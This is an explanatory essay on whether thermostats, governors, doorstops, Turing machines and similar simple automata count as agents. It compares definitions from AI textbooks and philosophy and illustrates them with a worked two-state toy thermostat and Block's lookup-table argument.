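# Are thermostats, governors and other simple automata agents?

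## Which machines are in dispute, and how do they work?

A thermostat senses the temperature of a room and switches a heater on or off to keep the temperature near a chosen value. The Dutch inventor Cornelis Drebbel was building thermostats for chicken incubators around 1620. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists now use the thermostat as a test case for what counts as an agent, which is, loosely, a thing that acts and is not merely acted on. Some present it as the simplest example of an agent, and others as the standard example of something that is not one.

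AI textbooks tend to take the first view. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge writes that "any control system can be viewed as an agent" in *Intelligent Agents*, an introductory chapter whose first example is the thermostat. Poole and Mackworth also call the thermostat an agent in the first edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*. They say it has embedded preferences, such as keeping the occupants of the room at a pleasant temperature, though it arguably does not know that these are its preferences. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on language models, treats the thermostat as the classic simple agent because it has a sensor and a switch for interacting with the world, and a very small model of that world (when the switch is on, the room gets warmer).

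In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) use the thermostat as a classic example of something most people would, they expect, be reluctant to call a true agent. They attribute this reluctance to the thermostat's lack of any internal process that could weigh one possible action against another. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) scores seven systems against a minimum standard for agenthood. The thermostat fails because, although it keeps a target temperature and compares the room with it, it cannot revise anything. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) acknowledges that some approaches in AI call thermostats agents, but sets that usage aside as broad and metaphorical because the paper is about the kind of agency that underlies human decisions.

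These writers agree on what a thermostat does but differ over what a thing must do, or be, to count as an agent. Even those more willing to call a thermostat an agent have reservations. Wooldridge concedes that people are not used to thinking of thermostats as agents, "and certainly not as intelligent agents", and lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) list the thermostat under "Simple (Uninteresting) Agents" because its decisions are trivial. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) starts from a comparison by the philosopher Daniel Dennett: if a rock rolls down a hill and a thermostat regulates a room, what principle tells us which of them has agency, and how much? A principle lenient enough to include the thermostat may also include the rock, since an observer can always describe the rock as having the goal of reaching the bottom. The paper concludes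 that the answer depends on the observer's prior choices, including where the system's boundary lies and what counts as a goal.

### Controllers, plants and feedback

Most of the vocabulary comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with such devices. A *controller* is the part of a system whose output acts on something else to influence its state. What it acts on is called the *plant*, which can be a room, a steam engine or a factory. Course notes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology describe a plant as a physical process that can be influenced from outside. The *set point* is the value of a variable that someone has built or adjusted the controller to maintain.

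A controller can work without measuring anything. A boiler on a timer runs for the same length of time whatever the temperature of the building, and a reference page from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, uses such a boiler to illustrate *open-loop* control. If a thermostat replaces the timer, the building's temperature determines when the boiler runs, and the loop is closed. This is *feedback*, in which the effects of a system's output return to it as input. The boiler changes the temperature, which then affects what the boiler does next.

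The feedback loop lets a controller cope with events that its builder did not foresee. If somebody opens a window, the timed boiler carries on as before and the room gets cold, while the thermostat keeps the heater on for longer. A control engineering textbook from Pearson reserves the word "regulator" for systems like the thermostat, which hold an output steady against unknown disturbances, and calls those that follow a changing reference signal "servo systems". Feedback can also stabilise some unstable plants (the systems being controlled), which open-loop control in general cannot do. In an example from the HKUST notes, a driver keeps a car on course by turning the wheel according to how far the car has strayed. Feedback does not guarantee success, though. Wooldridge points out that switching on the heater may have no effect if the door is open.

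People disagree about what counts as feedback. In 1956, the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described a dispute between theorists, who defined feedback as any circularity of action, and practical experimenters, who wanted an actual wire or nerve to carry the signal back. The experimenters objected that under the theorists' definition an ordinary pendulum has feedback, because its position and momentum affect each other. The theorists replied that a definition tied to wires and nerves would make the theory chaotic. The same dispute applies to any criterion of agency that requires only feedback.

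### State machines and policies

Arguments about thermostats often go wrong because people have different devices in mind. Kagan and colleagues note that modern thermostats may run a proportional-integral-derivative algorithm, which computes its output from the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. Older ones are simple on-off switches. It therefore helps to have one machine small enough to write out in full, using notation from the theory of computation.

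A *finite-state machine* is a device with a fixed, finite number of internal states and a rule that gives the next state from the present state and the present input. Teaching slides from Brown University's *Modeling* lecture list five ingredients: the states, the inputs, the outputs, the update rule and the state in which the machine starts. A *Moore machine* is a state machine whose output depends only on its present state. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, define it by a set of states X and two functions, where A is the set of possible actions and S the set of possible sensor readings:

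- a readout function r: X → A, which gives the action for each state;
- an update function u: X × S → X, which gives the next state from the present state and the latest reading.

The order of events matters. In each time step the machine first acts, then receives a reading, and only then changes state. The surroundings need a description too. Virgo and colleagues use a second type of machine for this, the Mealy machine, whose output may depend on its present input as well as on its state. If Y is the set of states of the environment, a single function e: Y × A → Y × S takes the environment's state and the controller's action and returns the environment's next state together with a sensor reading. Joined together, the two machines form one closed system. From controller state x and environment state y, the pair moves to

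(u(x, s), y′), where (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)).

In the formula, read from the inside out, the controller's state x determines the action r(x). The action changes the environment from y to y′ and produces the reading s, which changes the controller's state.

This notation does not determine what is an agent. Virgo and colleagues say that Moore machines are not inherently agent-like, nor Mealy machines environment-like, and that the two types could swap roles with only small changes to the mathematics. *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents*, a post from the Dovetail Research Fellowship, also explains how to turn a finite Mealy machine that gives one output per input into an equivalent Moore machine. The method splits each state into copies, one for each output it can produce, so that the state alone determines the output, which increases the number of states.

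A *policy* describes the same behaviour without mentioning states. It is a function π: S\* → A that gives a system's output for each history of inputs, where S\* is the set of all finite sequences of inputs, including the empty one. Wooldridge defines his "standard agent" by a function of this form. He then introduces a version with internal states and observes that it is no more powerful, because every machine with states behaves identically to some function from histories to actions. A policy therefore specifies what a device will do after any history of inputs, but not the mechanism inside it.

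### The toy thermostat

Notes from the University of Utah explain how to design a finite-state machine, using a home thermostat as the example. The designer lists the values that the circuit can send to the device it controls, and makes each one a state. The designer then lists the possible sensor readings and specifies which state follows each combination of state and reading.

The *toy thermostat* follows this recipe with two states, ON and OFF. In state ON the heater runs, and in state OFF it does not; that is the whole of the readout function. The sensor has three possible readings: "cold" at 19 degrees or below, "middle" at 20, and "hot" at 21 or above. (Temperatures come in whole degrees Celsius.) A cold reading sends the machine to ON, a hot reading sends it to OFF, and a middle reading leaves it as it is. The update function therefore has six entries:

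| Present state | Reading: cold | Reading: middle | Reading: hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ON | ON | ON | OFF |
| OFF | ON | OFF | OFF |

The plant is equally simple. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. If the machine starts in state ON with the room at 19 degrees, four steps bring everything back to where it began:

| Step | State | Room temperature | Reading | Next state |
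|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ON | 19 → 20 | middle | ON |
| 2 | ON | 20 → 21 | hot | OFF |
| 3 | OFF | 21 → 20 | middle | OFF |
| 4 | OFF | 20 → 19 | cold | ON |

The temperature goes 19, 20, 21, 20, 19 and repeats this cycle for as long as nothing interferes. The system enters the same cycle from any other starting point, sometimes after briefly moving away from it. If the machine starts in state OFF in a room at 15 degrees, the room first cools to 14, because a Moore machine acts before it takes a reading. The heater then runs until the room reaches 21.

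At 20 degrees the heater is on if the room has been warming and off if it has been cooling, although the sensor reading is the same in both cases. The toy thermostat therefore has one bit of memory. Wooldridge's thermostat, which he classes as "purely reactive", has no memory. It turns the heater on when the room is too cold and off when the temperature is OK. In the toy room, a memoryless device that heated at 19 degrees and stopped at 20 would switch the heater at every step, twice as often as the toy thermostat does.

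Engineers build this kind of gap between the two switching points into real devices and call it hysteresis. In a laboratory exercise from AGH's *Sequential Logic Circuits II*, students design a Moore machine that turns heating on below 20 degrees and off above 22, with a matching pair of thresholds for cooling. The word "thermostat" covers devices with and without such a memory, so a verdict on one kind may not apply to the other. Kagan and colleagues place "classical on/off thermostats" in their memoryless class and "Bang Bang thermostats", which also switch between fully on and fully off, in the class above it.

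The toy thermostat's policy is to heat if the most recent reading other than "middle" was cold, and not to heat if it was hot. If there has been no such reading, the starting state decides. There are infinitely many possible histories of readings, but they fall into two groups, those that leave the machine in ON and those that leave it in OFF. Any two histories in the same group lead to the same actions, whatever readings follow. *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* calls this property finite memory. Because the two groups call for different actions, a machine needs at least two states to have this policy.

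The room stays around 20 degrees, but this set point comes from the calibration of the sensor and does not appear in the table of transitions. If every threshold were five degrees higher, the same table would make the room cycle between 24 and 26. In the notation of Virgo and colleagues, the function e produces the readings, so the calibration is part of the environment. Someone who bought the thermostat in a shop would probably count the sensor as part of it. Abel and colleagues have such cases in mind when they say that one can draw the boundary around a thermostat in several ways. Here, the choice determines whether the controller contains its own set point.

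### The other machines

Four more machines join the toy thermostat as test cases, and the sections that follow apply each criterion of agency to them.

A doorstop holds a door open by blocking its path. Virgo and colleagues describe it as a machine with one state, one possible sensor reading and one possible action. Its update function therefore has a single entry, and the doorstop does its job without ever changing.

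The centrifugal governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Its spinning weights rise as the engine accelerates, and a linkage then partly closes the steam valve. James Watt designed his first in 1788, and Murrill, in *Fundamentals of Process Control Theory*, considers its use on the steam engine the first well-defined application of feedback control, although float valves had regulated water levels since antiquity. Unlike the toy thermostat, the governor works continuously, without discrete states or time steps.

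The Turing machine is an abstract device with a finite-state control that moves along an unbounded tape, reading and writing symbols. According to a course handout from the University of Pavia, one can adapt it to simulate the logic of any computer algorithm. The tape gives it memory with no fixed limit, which the toy thermostat lacks.

Ashby built the homeostat, an electromechanical device made of four interconnected units, in the late 1940s. When a disturbance pushes one of its variables beyond set limits, switches keep changing its circuits until the variables settle. The toy thermostat, by contrast, keeps the same six-entry table whatever happens to the room.

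## Is turning inputs into outputs enough to be an agent?

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on that environment through effectors. Effectors, which many authors now call actuators, are the parts that carry out the agent's output. The toy thermostat meets this definition because its thermometer is a sensor, its heater switch is an effector and the room is its environment. The textbook was new in 1995, when almost 200 colleges and universities taught from it. Franklin and Graesser's *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* (1996) lists its definition beside nine others then in use, several of them far more demanding.

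Russell and Norvig also rank agents by sophistication. As *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* summarizes the ranking, the lowest kind is the *simple reflex agent*, which applies fixed rules to whatever it currently perceives, and the thermostat is a standard example. That description fits Wooldridge's memoryless thermostat better than it fits the toy one, whose output at 20 degrees depends on its stored bit as well as the current reading. The next kind, the *model-based reflex agent*, adds a simple internal model, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's record of where it has been. It is harder to say whether a single stored bit counts as a model, but the toy thermostat is an agent on this ranking either way.

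The second edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, first defines an agent as "something that acts in an environment", without mentioning sensors. Its examples include people, dogs, worms, robots, trading programs, corporations and a lamp. The lamp is hard to reconcile with the rest of the page, where Poole and Mackworth write that agents receive information through sensors and that their actions depend on it. An ordinary lamp meets that description only if its switch counts as a sensor.

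The first edition, under the heading *Agent Systems*, divides an agent into a body and a controller. The body's sensors convert stimuli such as light or sound into percepts, the controller turns percepts into commands, and the body's actuators turn commands into actions. In the toy thermostat, the six-entry table is the controller, and the thermometer and heater switch make up the body. The set point lies in the thermometer's calibration, so it is part of the agent's body rather than its controller.

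The controller computes a function from the sequence of percepts to the sequence of commands, and each command may depend only on the percepts received so far. In *The Agent Function*, Poole and Mackworth call this a *causal transduction* and suggest that one can see it as the most general specification of an agent. It is a policy with the timing made explicit. The doorstop also has a causal transduction, which gives the same command whatever has happened. Their psychological terms also apply to very simple devices. A "belief state" is whatever the agent has remembered. For a device that follows a fixed list of instructions, it may be only a counter marking its place in the list, and for the toy thermostat it is one bit.

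Wooldridge requires a purpose and some independence. He defines an agent as a computer system in some environment that can act there autonomously to meet its design objectives, where "autonomously" means without intervention from people or other systems. His examples include the thermostat and xbiff, a background program that monitors a user's email and changes an icon on the screen to show whether any is unread. He notes that xbiff's decision making is as simple as the thermostat's. He does not consider software objects, the bundles of data and procedures that make up many programs, autonomous in this sense, because once an object makes a procedure public, other objects can run it at any time and the object has no control over whether it runs.

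### Does everything qualify?

One objection to definitions this broad is that they exclude nothing. Franklin and Graesser argue that if a program's environment is whatever supplies its input and receives its output, and if receiving input is sensing and producing output is acting, then "every program is an agent". The same objection applies outside software. A stone in the sun takes in light and gives off heat, and a doorstop is pushed by a door and pushes back. (The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued similarly about computation, that any ordinary object can count as running any finite-state machine.) If the stone is an agent too, calling a thermostat an agent gives no information about thermostats.

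In a passage that Franklin and Graesser quote, Russell and Norvig describe the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization" that sorts the world into agents and non-agents. On this view, the question is whether describing a system as an agent helps us analyze it. It helps a little with a thermostat, because the owner of a cold room can ask whether the sensor misreads the temperature, the rule is wrong or the heater fails to respond, and each fault needs a different repair. Describing a stone in terms of sensors and effectors adds nothing to the physics of heat. Some writers have tried to measure how much the agent description helps by comparing its length with that of the physical description.

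The answer defends the textbooks, but it weakens arguments that quote them. If Russell and Norvig never meant their definition to divide the world into agents and non-agents, they are using the word for a different purpose than a philosopher who denies that thermostats are agents. That a thermostat meets their definition is then no evidence against the philosopher.

### An agenda, and effects that come back

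Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would separate agents from ordinary programs, though they expected it to fail in borderline cases. On their definition, an autonomous agent belongs to an environment, which it keeps sensing and acting on. Its actions must serve an agenda of its own and influence what it senses later.

A payroll program fails Franklin and Graesser's test for agency on two counts, because its output does not normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then does nothing until someone calls it again. A spell checker that runs on request fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects errors as a person types might pass. A thermostat passes, at what Franklin and Graesser call the low end of agency, with one or two senses, a single action and "an absurdly simple control structure". They accept this result and a similar one for bacteria, remarking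 that strange things sometimes happen at the extremes.

The governor meets their definition for the same reason the thermostat does, because closing the steam valve changes how fast its own weights will spin. The doorstop fails because it has only one possible reading, and nothing it does can alter what it senses. An ordinary lamp also fails, since it lights the room without sensing it. The condition about later sensing therefore excludes some of what the broader definitions include.

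Franklin and Graesser's requirement that an agent's actions affect what it senses later works less well on physical objects than on programs, because circular causation is everywhere in nature, as Ashby's theorists insisted. A warm stone heats the air around it, and the air then affects how fast the stone cools. To exclude the stone, Franklin and Graesser need either a stricter account of sensing, which they do not supply, or their requirement that an agent pursue its own agenda. But the agenda requirement is lenient. Somebody else may have designed the agenda, and the drives behind it need not appear anywhere in the mechanism, since an observer can sometimes infer them from how the parts affect one another. The requirement therefore admits the toy thermostat, whose transition table does not include 20 degrees. It also makes it hard to explain why an observer cannot credit the stone with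 a drive to reach the temperature of its surroundings.

Franklin and Graesser test the idea of an agenda by imagining an agent whose only drive is to do whatever George says. It consults George and then obeys him. They count it as autonomous because both the consulting and the obeying serve its own drive, though they consider it a borderline case and call it quite useless. They also admit that the class of agents they have defined is too large to be useful without further conditions.

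### The thermostat website

A thought experiment from an online forum replaces the thermostat with a web form that isn't connected to a sensor or heater. A visitor types in the thermostat's state and the temperature, and the page displays a setting for the heater. The page performs the same computation as the thermostat but, according to the person who proposed the experiment, lacks its apparent agency.

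Suppose the toy thermostat is in state OFF and the room has cooled to 19 degrees. The thermostat switches to ON, and one step later the room is back at 20. A visitor who enters "OFF" and "19" on the website gets the correct answer, "ON", from the same table. If nobody then turns on the heater, the room is at 18 degrees one step later and at 17 the step after that. In the notation for joined machines, the website has the readout function r and the update function u, but its output r(x) goes to a screen and never enters e, the function that governs the room. Its readings are whatever the visitor types.

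If one cable connected a thermometer to the form and another connected the page to the heater, the result would be a thermostat again, with its rule running on a distant server and the table unchanged. So anyone who holds that the thermostat is an agent and the website is not must find the difference somewhere other than the mapping from inputs to outputs. According to the forum comment, the difference is in the fit between the device and the world. The comment compares the thermostat with route-planning software, which computes far more because it searches for the best way around obstacles. But the route planner works from a stored map and displays directions, whereas the thermostat reads the temperature of an actual room and drives an actual heater.

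The website arguably does act on something. Poole and Mackworth count typed words as stimuli, the keyboard as a sensor and the display of information as an action, so by their definition the website seems to be an agent whose environment is the visitor. Wooldridge's xbiff also only changes what is on a screen. But xbiff checks the mail without waiting for a request, while the website answers when somebody calls it, like the software objects that Wooldridge says have no control over their own behaviour.

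The case is harder if the visitor types in the true temperature at every step and always sets the heater as the page directs. The website's output then affects its later input, and the room stays near 20 degrees. Franklin and Graesser would still exclude the website if they applied a remark they make just before their formal definition but leave out of it, that no other entity should have to feed an agent its input, or interpret and use its output. Applied strictly, this would also exclude the thermostat, because a heater has to respond to its signal, unless the heater counts as the thermostat's own effector or as part of the room. Their example of George suggests a better description, in which the visitor is the agent, with a drive to do what the page displays, and the website takes George's place.

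Franklin and Graesser argue that whether a system is an agent depends on its environment. They say a robot with only visual sensors stops being an agent in the dark, though nothing inside it has changed. By the same reasoning, a thermostat still in its box would not be an agent either. But a working connection to the world can't be enough to make something an agent, because the stone in the sun has one too.

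### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, make the verdict relative to a description. They were asking whether artificial systems could be moral agents without having minds, and needed a notion of agent that did not presuppose mental states. They give three guidelines:

- interactivity, which is responding to a stimulus by a change of state;
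- autonomy, which is the ability to change state without a stimulus;
- adaptability, which is the ability to change the "transition rules" by which the state changes.

A system has or lacks these properties at a *level of abstraction*, which is a chosen set of observable features used to describe it. *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004), by the same two authors, responds to philosophers who had attacked all talk of levels. It argues for keeping levels in a refined, epistemological form, as part of how people come to know a system.

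At the level of its six-entry table, the toy thermostat is interactive, because a hot or cold reading can change its state. It is not autonomous, because nothing else changes its state, and it is not adaptable, because the table is fixed. These answers depend on the level of description. Suppose an observer leaves out the stored state and describes the device as a rule from the latest reading to a heater setting. A "middle" reading then leads to heating after a cold reading but not after a hot one. The rule changes, so the device is adaptable at this level. Suppose instead that the observer can see the heater but not the sensor readings. The heater runs for two steps, stops for two and starts again with no visible stimulus, so the device is autonomous at this level.

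The same six entries thus have each of the three properties under some description, but none of these descriptions gives them all three. Once an observer has fixed the level, that determines the answer. The choice of level is still open to argument, much as the verdict for Abel and colleagues depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Leaving out the stored state seems a poor choice here, because a complete description takes only one more bit, and the adaptability disappears when that bit is included.

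The other simple machines differ when each is described at its most natural level. The doorstop meets none of the guidelines, and Ashby's pendulum, once it is swinging, changes state without a stimulus. The homeostat has the best claim to being an agent because it reacts to a disturbance and keeps changing its circuitry, and so the rule by which its variables evolve, after the disturbance has stopped.

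Floridi and Sanders present a larger class of agents as the main drawback of their approach, and some critics think this drawback is too serious. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca argues that the tentacles of an octopus also satisfy the three criteria, as part of a case against treating existing AI systems as agents comparable to humans and other organisms. The example is awkward for anyone who thinks that the octopus is the agent and the tentacle only a part of it. It would be less awkward for Franklin and Graesser, who allow agents to have agents as parts and count each control layer of Herbert, a mobile robot, as an agent.

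### Conditions that a thermostat fails

Treating "agent" as a loose tool works badly for people who need to decide which systems count as agents. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) complains that competing benchmarks for AI agents rest on different unstated assumptions about what an agent is, and that policymakers may come to rely on obsolete or incomplete definitions. Bent proposes minimum requirements for the label "agent" in AI research, and deliberately avoids the philosophical term "agency". To qualify, a system must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, plan over several steps in pursuit of goals that adapt to circumstances, and maintain some representation of the environment's state that persists between interactions.

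Bent's first requirement excludes simple input-output mappings, so the thermostat website fails it. The toy thermostat meets it because it heats the room. It arguably meets the third requirement too, because its stored bit carries information about earlier temperatures, whereas a memoryless thermostat would fail. Both kinds of thermostat fail the second requirement, because their target is fixed and they plan nothing. Bent judges that a standard robot vacuum cleaner qualifies, because it has a map and uses simple strategies such as returning to its charger.

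Bent draws the line less consistently than the three requirements suggest. He excludes static expert systems, which give predefined answers within a specialist field, partly because they cannot learn. But learning is not one of the requirements, and the vacuum cleaner cannot improve with experience either. Bent also credits Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook with a list of five characteristics (autonomous operation, perception, persistence, adaptation, and the creation and pursuit of goals) that is much stricter than the sentence Franklin and Graesser quote from the book. The same textbook can therefore be cited both for counting the thermostat as an agent and for excluding it.

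*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* sets a higher standard. An agent must be able to build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably carry out the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The paper's illustration is a choice between walking to campus and taking the bus. Getting wet has a utility of −10 and exercise a utility of +5, so walking is worth −5 if it rains and +5 if it does not. With a 0.8 chance of rain, the expected utility of walking is

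(0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3,

and the rational choice is the bus if it scores higher than that. The agent makes a copy of its model for each option and works out what would follow in each copy.

To meet this standard, a thermostat would have to represent the room with the heater on and with it off, then compare the two. The toy thermostat only looks up the entry for its present state and reading. Its designer compared the two outcomes once and wrote the results into the table. To show that this kind of deliberation is central to agency, the paper cites experiments in which people's sense of agency was strongest when they had alternative actions with distinct outcomes. These experiments measure how people experience their own choices. They support the standard as an account of human agency, which is its purpose in the paper, but have little bearing on whether simpler systems have another kind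 of agency. The paper acknowledges that different fields may need different concepts of agency.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from September 2026, requires an agent to have standing intentions, perceive its situation, appraise what matters in it, choose among permitted behaviours, and revise how it behaves in response to feedback. A system that fails any one of these requirements does not qualify. A thermostat can act without a command when the temperature crosses its threshold, but the threshold is fixed, the device appraises nothing, and its builder wired in the response. The paper calls such behaviour "triggered", as opposed to commanded or proactive.

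The paper then separates whether a system is an agent from whether it acts on somebody's behalf. A *mandate* is a record of what a system is to do for a person, which that person creates by authorising the system and can revoke. A thermostat's set point is a minimal and partial mandate, because whoever turns the dial gives the device a task and can change or cancel it. The paper calls the thermostat a "delegated system" because it has a mandate but no agency. The other three categories are delegated agents, which have both, autonomous agents, which have agency but no mandate, and systems with neither. The toy thermostat, which has no dial, seems to belong in the last category, because the paper does not count settings that express only the designer's objectives as a mandate from the user.

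Delegation alone does not settle whether a thermostat is an agent. Wooldridge and colleagues describe keeping the room at temperature as the thermostat's "delegated goal", and still list it among the agents. These writers also use "autonomous" in different senses. Wooldridge applies it to a device that runs without intervention, so a thermostat qualifies even though its owner chose the temperature. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* would deny that the thermostat is autonomous because the owner has continuing authority over the set point, even if it met the other conditions for being an agent. Franklin and Graesser count an agenda supplied by somebody else as the device's own, so they would classify a thermostat the same way whether or not it had a dial.

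## Does it matter whether the machine is a lookup table, a finite-state machine or a Turing machine?

These machines differ in how much of the past can influence what they do now. A memoryless lookup table uses only the latest reading. A finite-state machine can also use what its current state retains of earlier readings, and a Turing machine can store any number of earlier readings on its unlimited tape.

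More memory makes new behaviour possible. No memoryless device can match the toy thermostat at 20 degrees, and *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* describes a device that no finite-state machine can match. The device reads a stream of 0s and 1s, and outputs a 1 whenever the number of 1s so far is a perfect square. If a finite-state machine reads only 1s, it must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on its outputs repeat at regular intervals. But the gaps between perfect squares (1, 4, 9, 16, 25) keep growing, so no repeating pattern can match them for ever. A Turing machine can match the device because it can keep the count on its tape.

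Counting squares does not look any more like acting than keeping a room warm does. There is also reason to doubt that agency requires a Turing machine. Every computer ever built has limited storage, so strictly speaking it is a finite-state machine with an enormous number of states. If agency required a Turing machine's unlimited memory, no physical computer could be an agent, and arguably no person could either.

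### The control and the tape

Alan Turing introduced his machine in *On Computable Numbers* (1936) by comparing it with a person who calculates on squared paper. The person has a limited number of states of mind, and the paper holds everything else. The machine likewise consists of a control with finitely many states and a tape of squares, each of which is blank or contains a symbol. At each step the control reads one square. Its table then gives the symbol to write there, the direction to move and the next state. Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, write this rule as a function

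δ: Q × Γ → Q × Γ × {L, R},

where Q is the set of control states, Γ is the set of symbols, and L and R stand for left and right.

A very small Turing machine can add one to a number written as a row of strokes. If the control reads a stroke, it leaves the stroke alone and moves right. If it reads a blank, it writes a stroke and stops. When it starts at the left end of three strokes, it passes over them and leaves four.

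If we treat this machine and its tape as one system, it computes a function that turns three into four. While it runs, nothing outside affects it and it affects nothing outside, so it has no environment to sense or act on. It resembles the thermostat website, which calculates an answer for somebody else to use.

We can instead treat the control alone as the candidate agent and the tape as its environment. The control then has a sensor, which reads the current square, and actuators, which write and move. In the notation for joined machines, the environment's state y is the contents of the tape together with the control's position, and the function e takes y and the control's action and returns the altered tape and the next symbol. The control also meets Franklin and Graesser's condition that an agent's actions affect what it later senses, because moving right determines which square it reads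 next.

The psychologist Andrew Wells argued in *Turing's Analysis of Computation and Theories of Cognitive Architecture* (1998) that the second description is more faithful to Turing's analysis. The control corresponds to the mind of the person calculating, and the tape to the paper, which is part of that person's surroundings. Wells thought cognitive scientists were wrong to model the mind as the entire machine, tape included.

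A tape is a less demanding environment than the toy room, though, because its symbols change only when the control changes them, whereas the room cools whenever the heater is off. The control therefore never has to cope with a disturbance. Turing deliberately excluded outside influence by limiting his paper to *automatic machines*, whose present configuration fully determines each step. He distinguished these from *choice machines*, which sometimes stop and wait for an outside operator to choose how they continue. A choice machine responds to something outside itself, but the operator makes the choices, so it is not obviously a better candidate for agency.

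Someone in an online discussion of finite-state agents asked how starting a Turing machine, whose control is a finite automaton, on an empty tape differs from putting a finite automaton in a world that contains something it can write on and read back. The reply was that a limit on internal states restricts only the device's own memory. If the world keeps a record of what the device does, and the device can later read it, the two together can do things the device could not do alone. The same control is therefore a finite-state machine on its own and part of a Turing machine when the tape is included. Anyone who holds that Turing machines can be agents and finite-state machines cannot has to explain why external memory makes the difference.

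### Sorting agents by their memory

Koohestani and colleagues classify AI agents by the memory their software lets them keep between steps. "Regular" agents have bounded memory and correspond to finite automata. "Context-free" agents also have a stack, an unlimited store from which they can retrieve only the most recently added item. "TC", or Turing-complete, agents can read and write anywhere in an unlimited store.

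Their example is a system that books a flight to London for under $500. A regular version has a fixed set of blanks to fill in, such as the date and the budget, and books the flight after the user confirms. A context-free version can also interrupt the booking to check the user's calendar, return to where it left off, and nest such subtasks to any depth. A Turing-complete version can also take unlimited notes and reread any of them.

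An agent's class determines what engineers can verify about it. For a regular agent, existing software can calculate the probability that it will book a flight without the user's confirmation, given a model of how its tools and users respond. For a context-free agent, engineers can still analyse which situations it might reach, but they have no general method for determining whether two such agents behave identically. For a Turing-complete agent, they have no general method for determining whether it will reach an unsafe state, unless they limit its running time or storage, or replace it with a simplified finite model. Koohestani and colleagues therefore recommend using the weakest class that can do the job.

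None of this tests whether something is an agent, because the classification starts with systems already called agents. Its regular class includes simple rule-based workflows built with services such as IFTTT, which carry out a set action when a set event occurs. The toy thermostat would be a regular agent with two states, and a doorstop would be one with a single state. The same software can change class if an engineer removes a limit on its storage. Several regular agents that share an unlimited store can also simulate a Turing machine together, using the store as the tape.

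A Turing machine can do nothing except arithmetic and still be unpredictable, in the sense that no general method can predict what it will do. For example, it might check one number after another for some property and stop if it finds a number that has it. This kind of unpredictability therefore doesn't seem to give a machine a better claim to agency.

### A thermostat with five billion rows

Two devices can also behave identically while working differently. The toy thermostat's table has six entries because it looks up each next state from the present state and the latest reading. A lookup table in the full sense has no such shortcut and needs a row for every possible history of readings. With three possible readings, there are three histories of length one, nine of length two, and so on. For 20 steps the table needs

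3 + 3² + … + 3²⁰ = 5,230,176,600 rows,

plus one more for the heater's setting before any reading arrives. At one bit per row, this would take up about 650 megabytes, so somebody could actually build it. For 40 steps the table would need about 18 billion billion rows.

A single run in the undisturbed toy room uses only 20 of the five billion rows. The rest cover what might have happened instead, for example if somebody had opened a window at the seventh step. For the first 20 steps, the two devices respond identically to every possible sequence of readings, so nobody could tell them apart by watching the thermometer and the heater. After that, the large table has no more rows, while the six-entry table still works.

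In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a lookup table to argue that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. He imagined programmers who list every sensible conversation that could take place within a set time, such as an hour. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. The machine could converse for an hour as sensibly as a person, but Block concluded that it had the intelligence of a toaster and that any intelligence in its answers belonged to the programmers.

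One objection is that the list would be far too long to store. Block replied that he was attacking the claim that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly, and that a machine need only be conceivable to refute a claim about what intelligence is. The objection matters more for real machines, because a real device that responds well to a great variety of long histories must be using a method that needs less storage than looking up each one.

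Block was writing about intelligence, but the same argument applies to agency. Suppose we connect the five-billion-row table to the toy thermostat's sensor and heater, so that it controls the same room equally well for 20 steps. Anyone who counts the toy thermostat as an agent but not the large table must hold that agency depends on internal workings. This comparison is less persuasive than Block's because his argument replaces a person's thinking with a list, while the toy thermostat is already a table and has hardly any process to replace.

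### Does agent-like behaviour require agent-like structure?

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations (the search for a mathematical theory of agents), asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Block's machine suggests that it does not, if every conceivable device counts. Later researchers have therefore looked for conditions under which the implication holds. In *Agent structure problem*, the research group Dovetail states a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure.

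In *Agent*, the group proposes that this structure has five parts:

- a boundary that separates the system from its environment;
- input and output channels;
- a model of the world;
- a representation of values;
- a mechanism, such as planning or search, that uses the model and the values to choose actions.

Dovetail wants to explain systems that steer the world towards particular outcomes in many different environments. Such a system needs outputs to affect its surroundings. Actions that help in one environment may do harm in another, so a system that reliably succeeds must use its inputs to work out which environment it is in. Dovetail concludes that it must have some kind of model. The group accepts that the five parts may blend into one another, and that a system can have agent structure to a greater or lesser degree.

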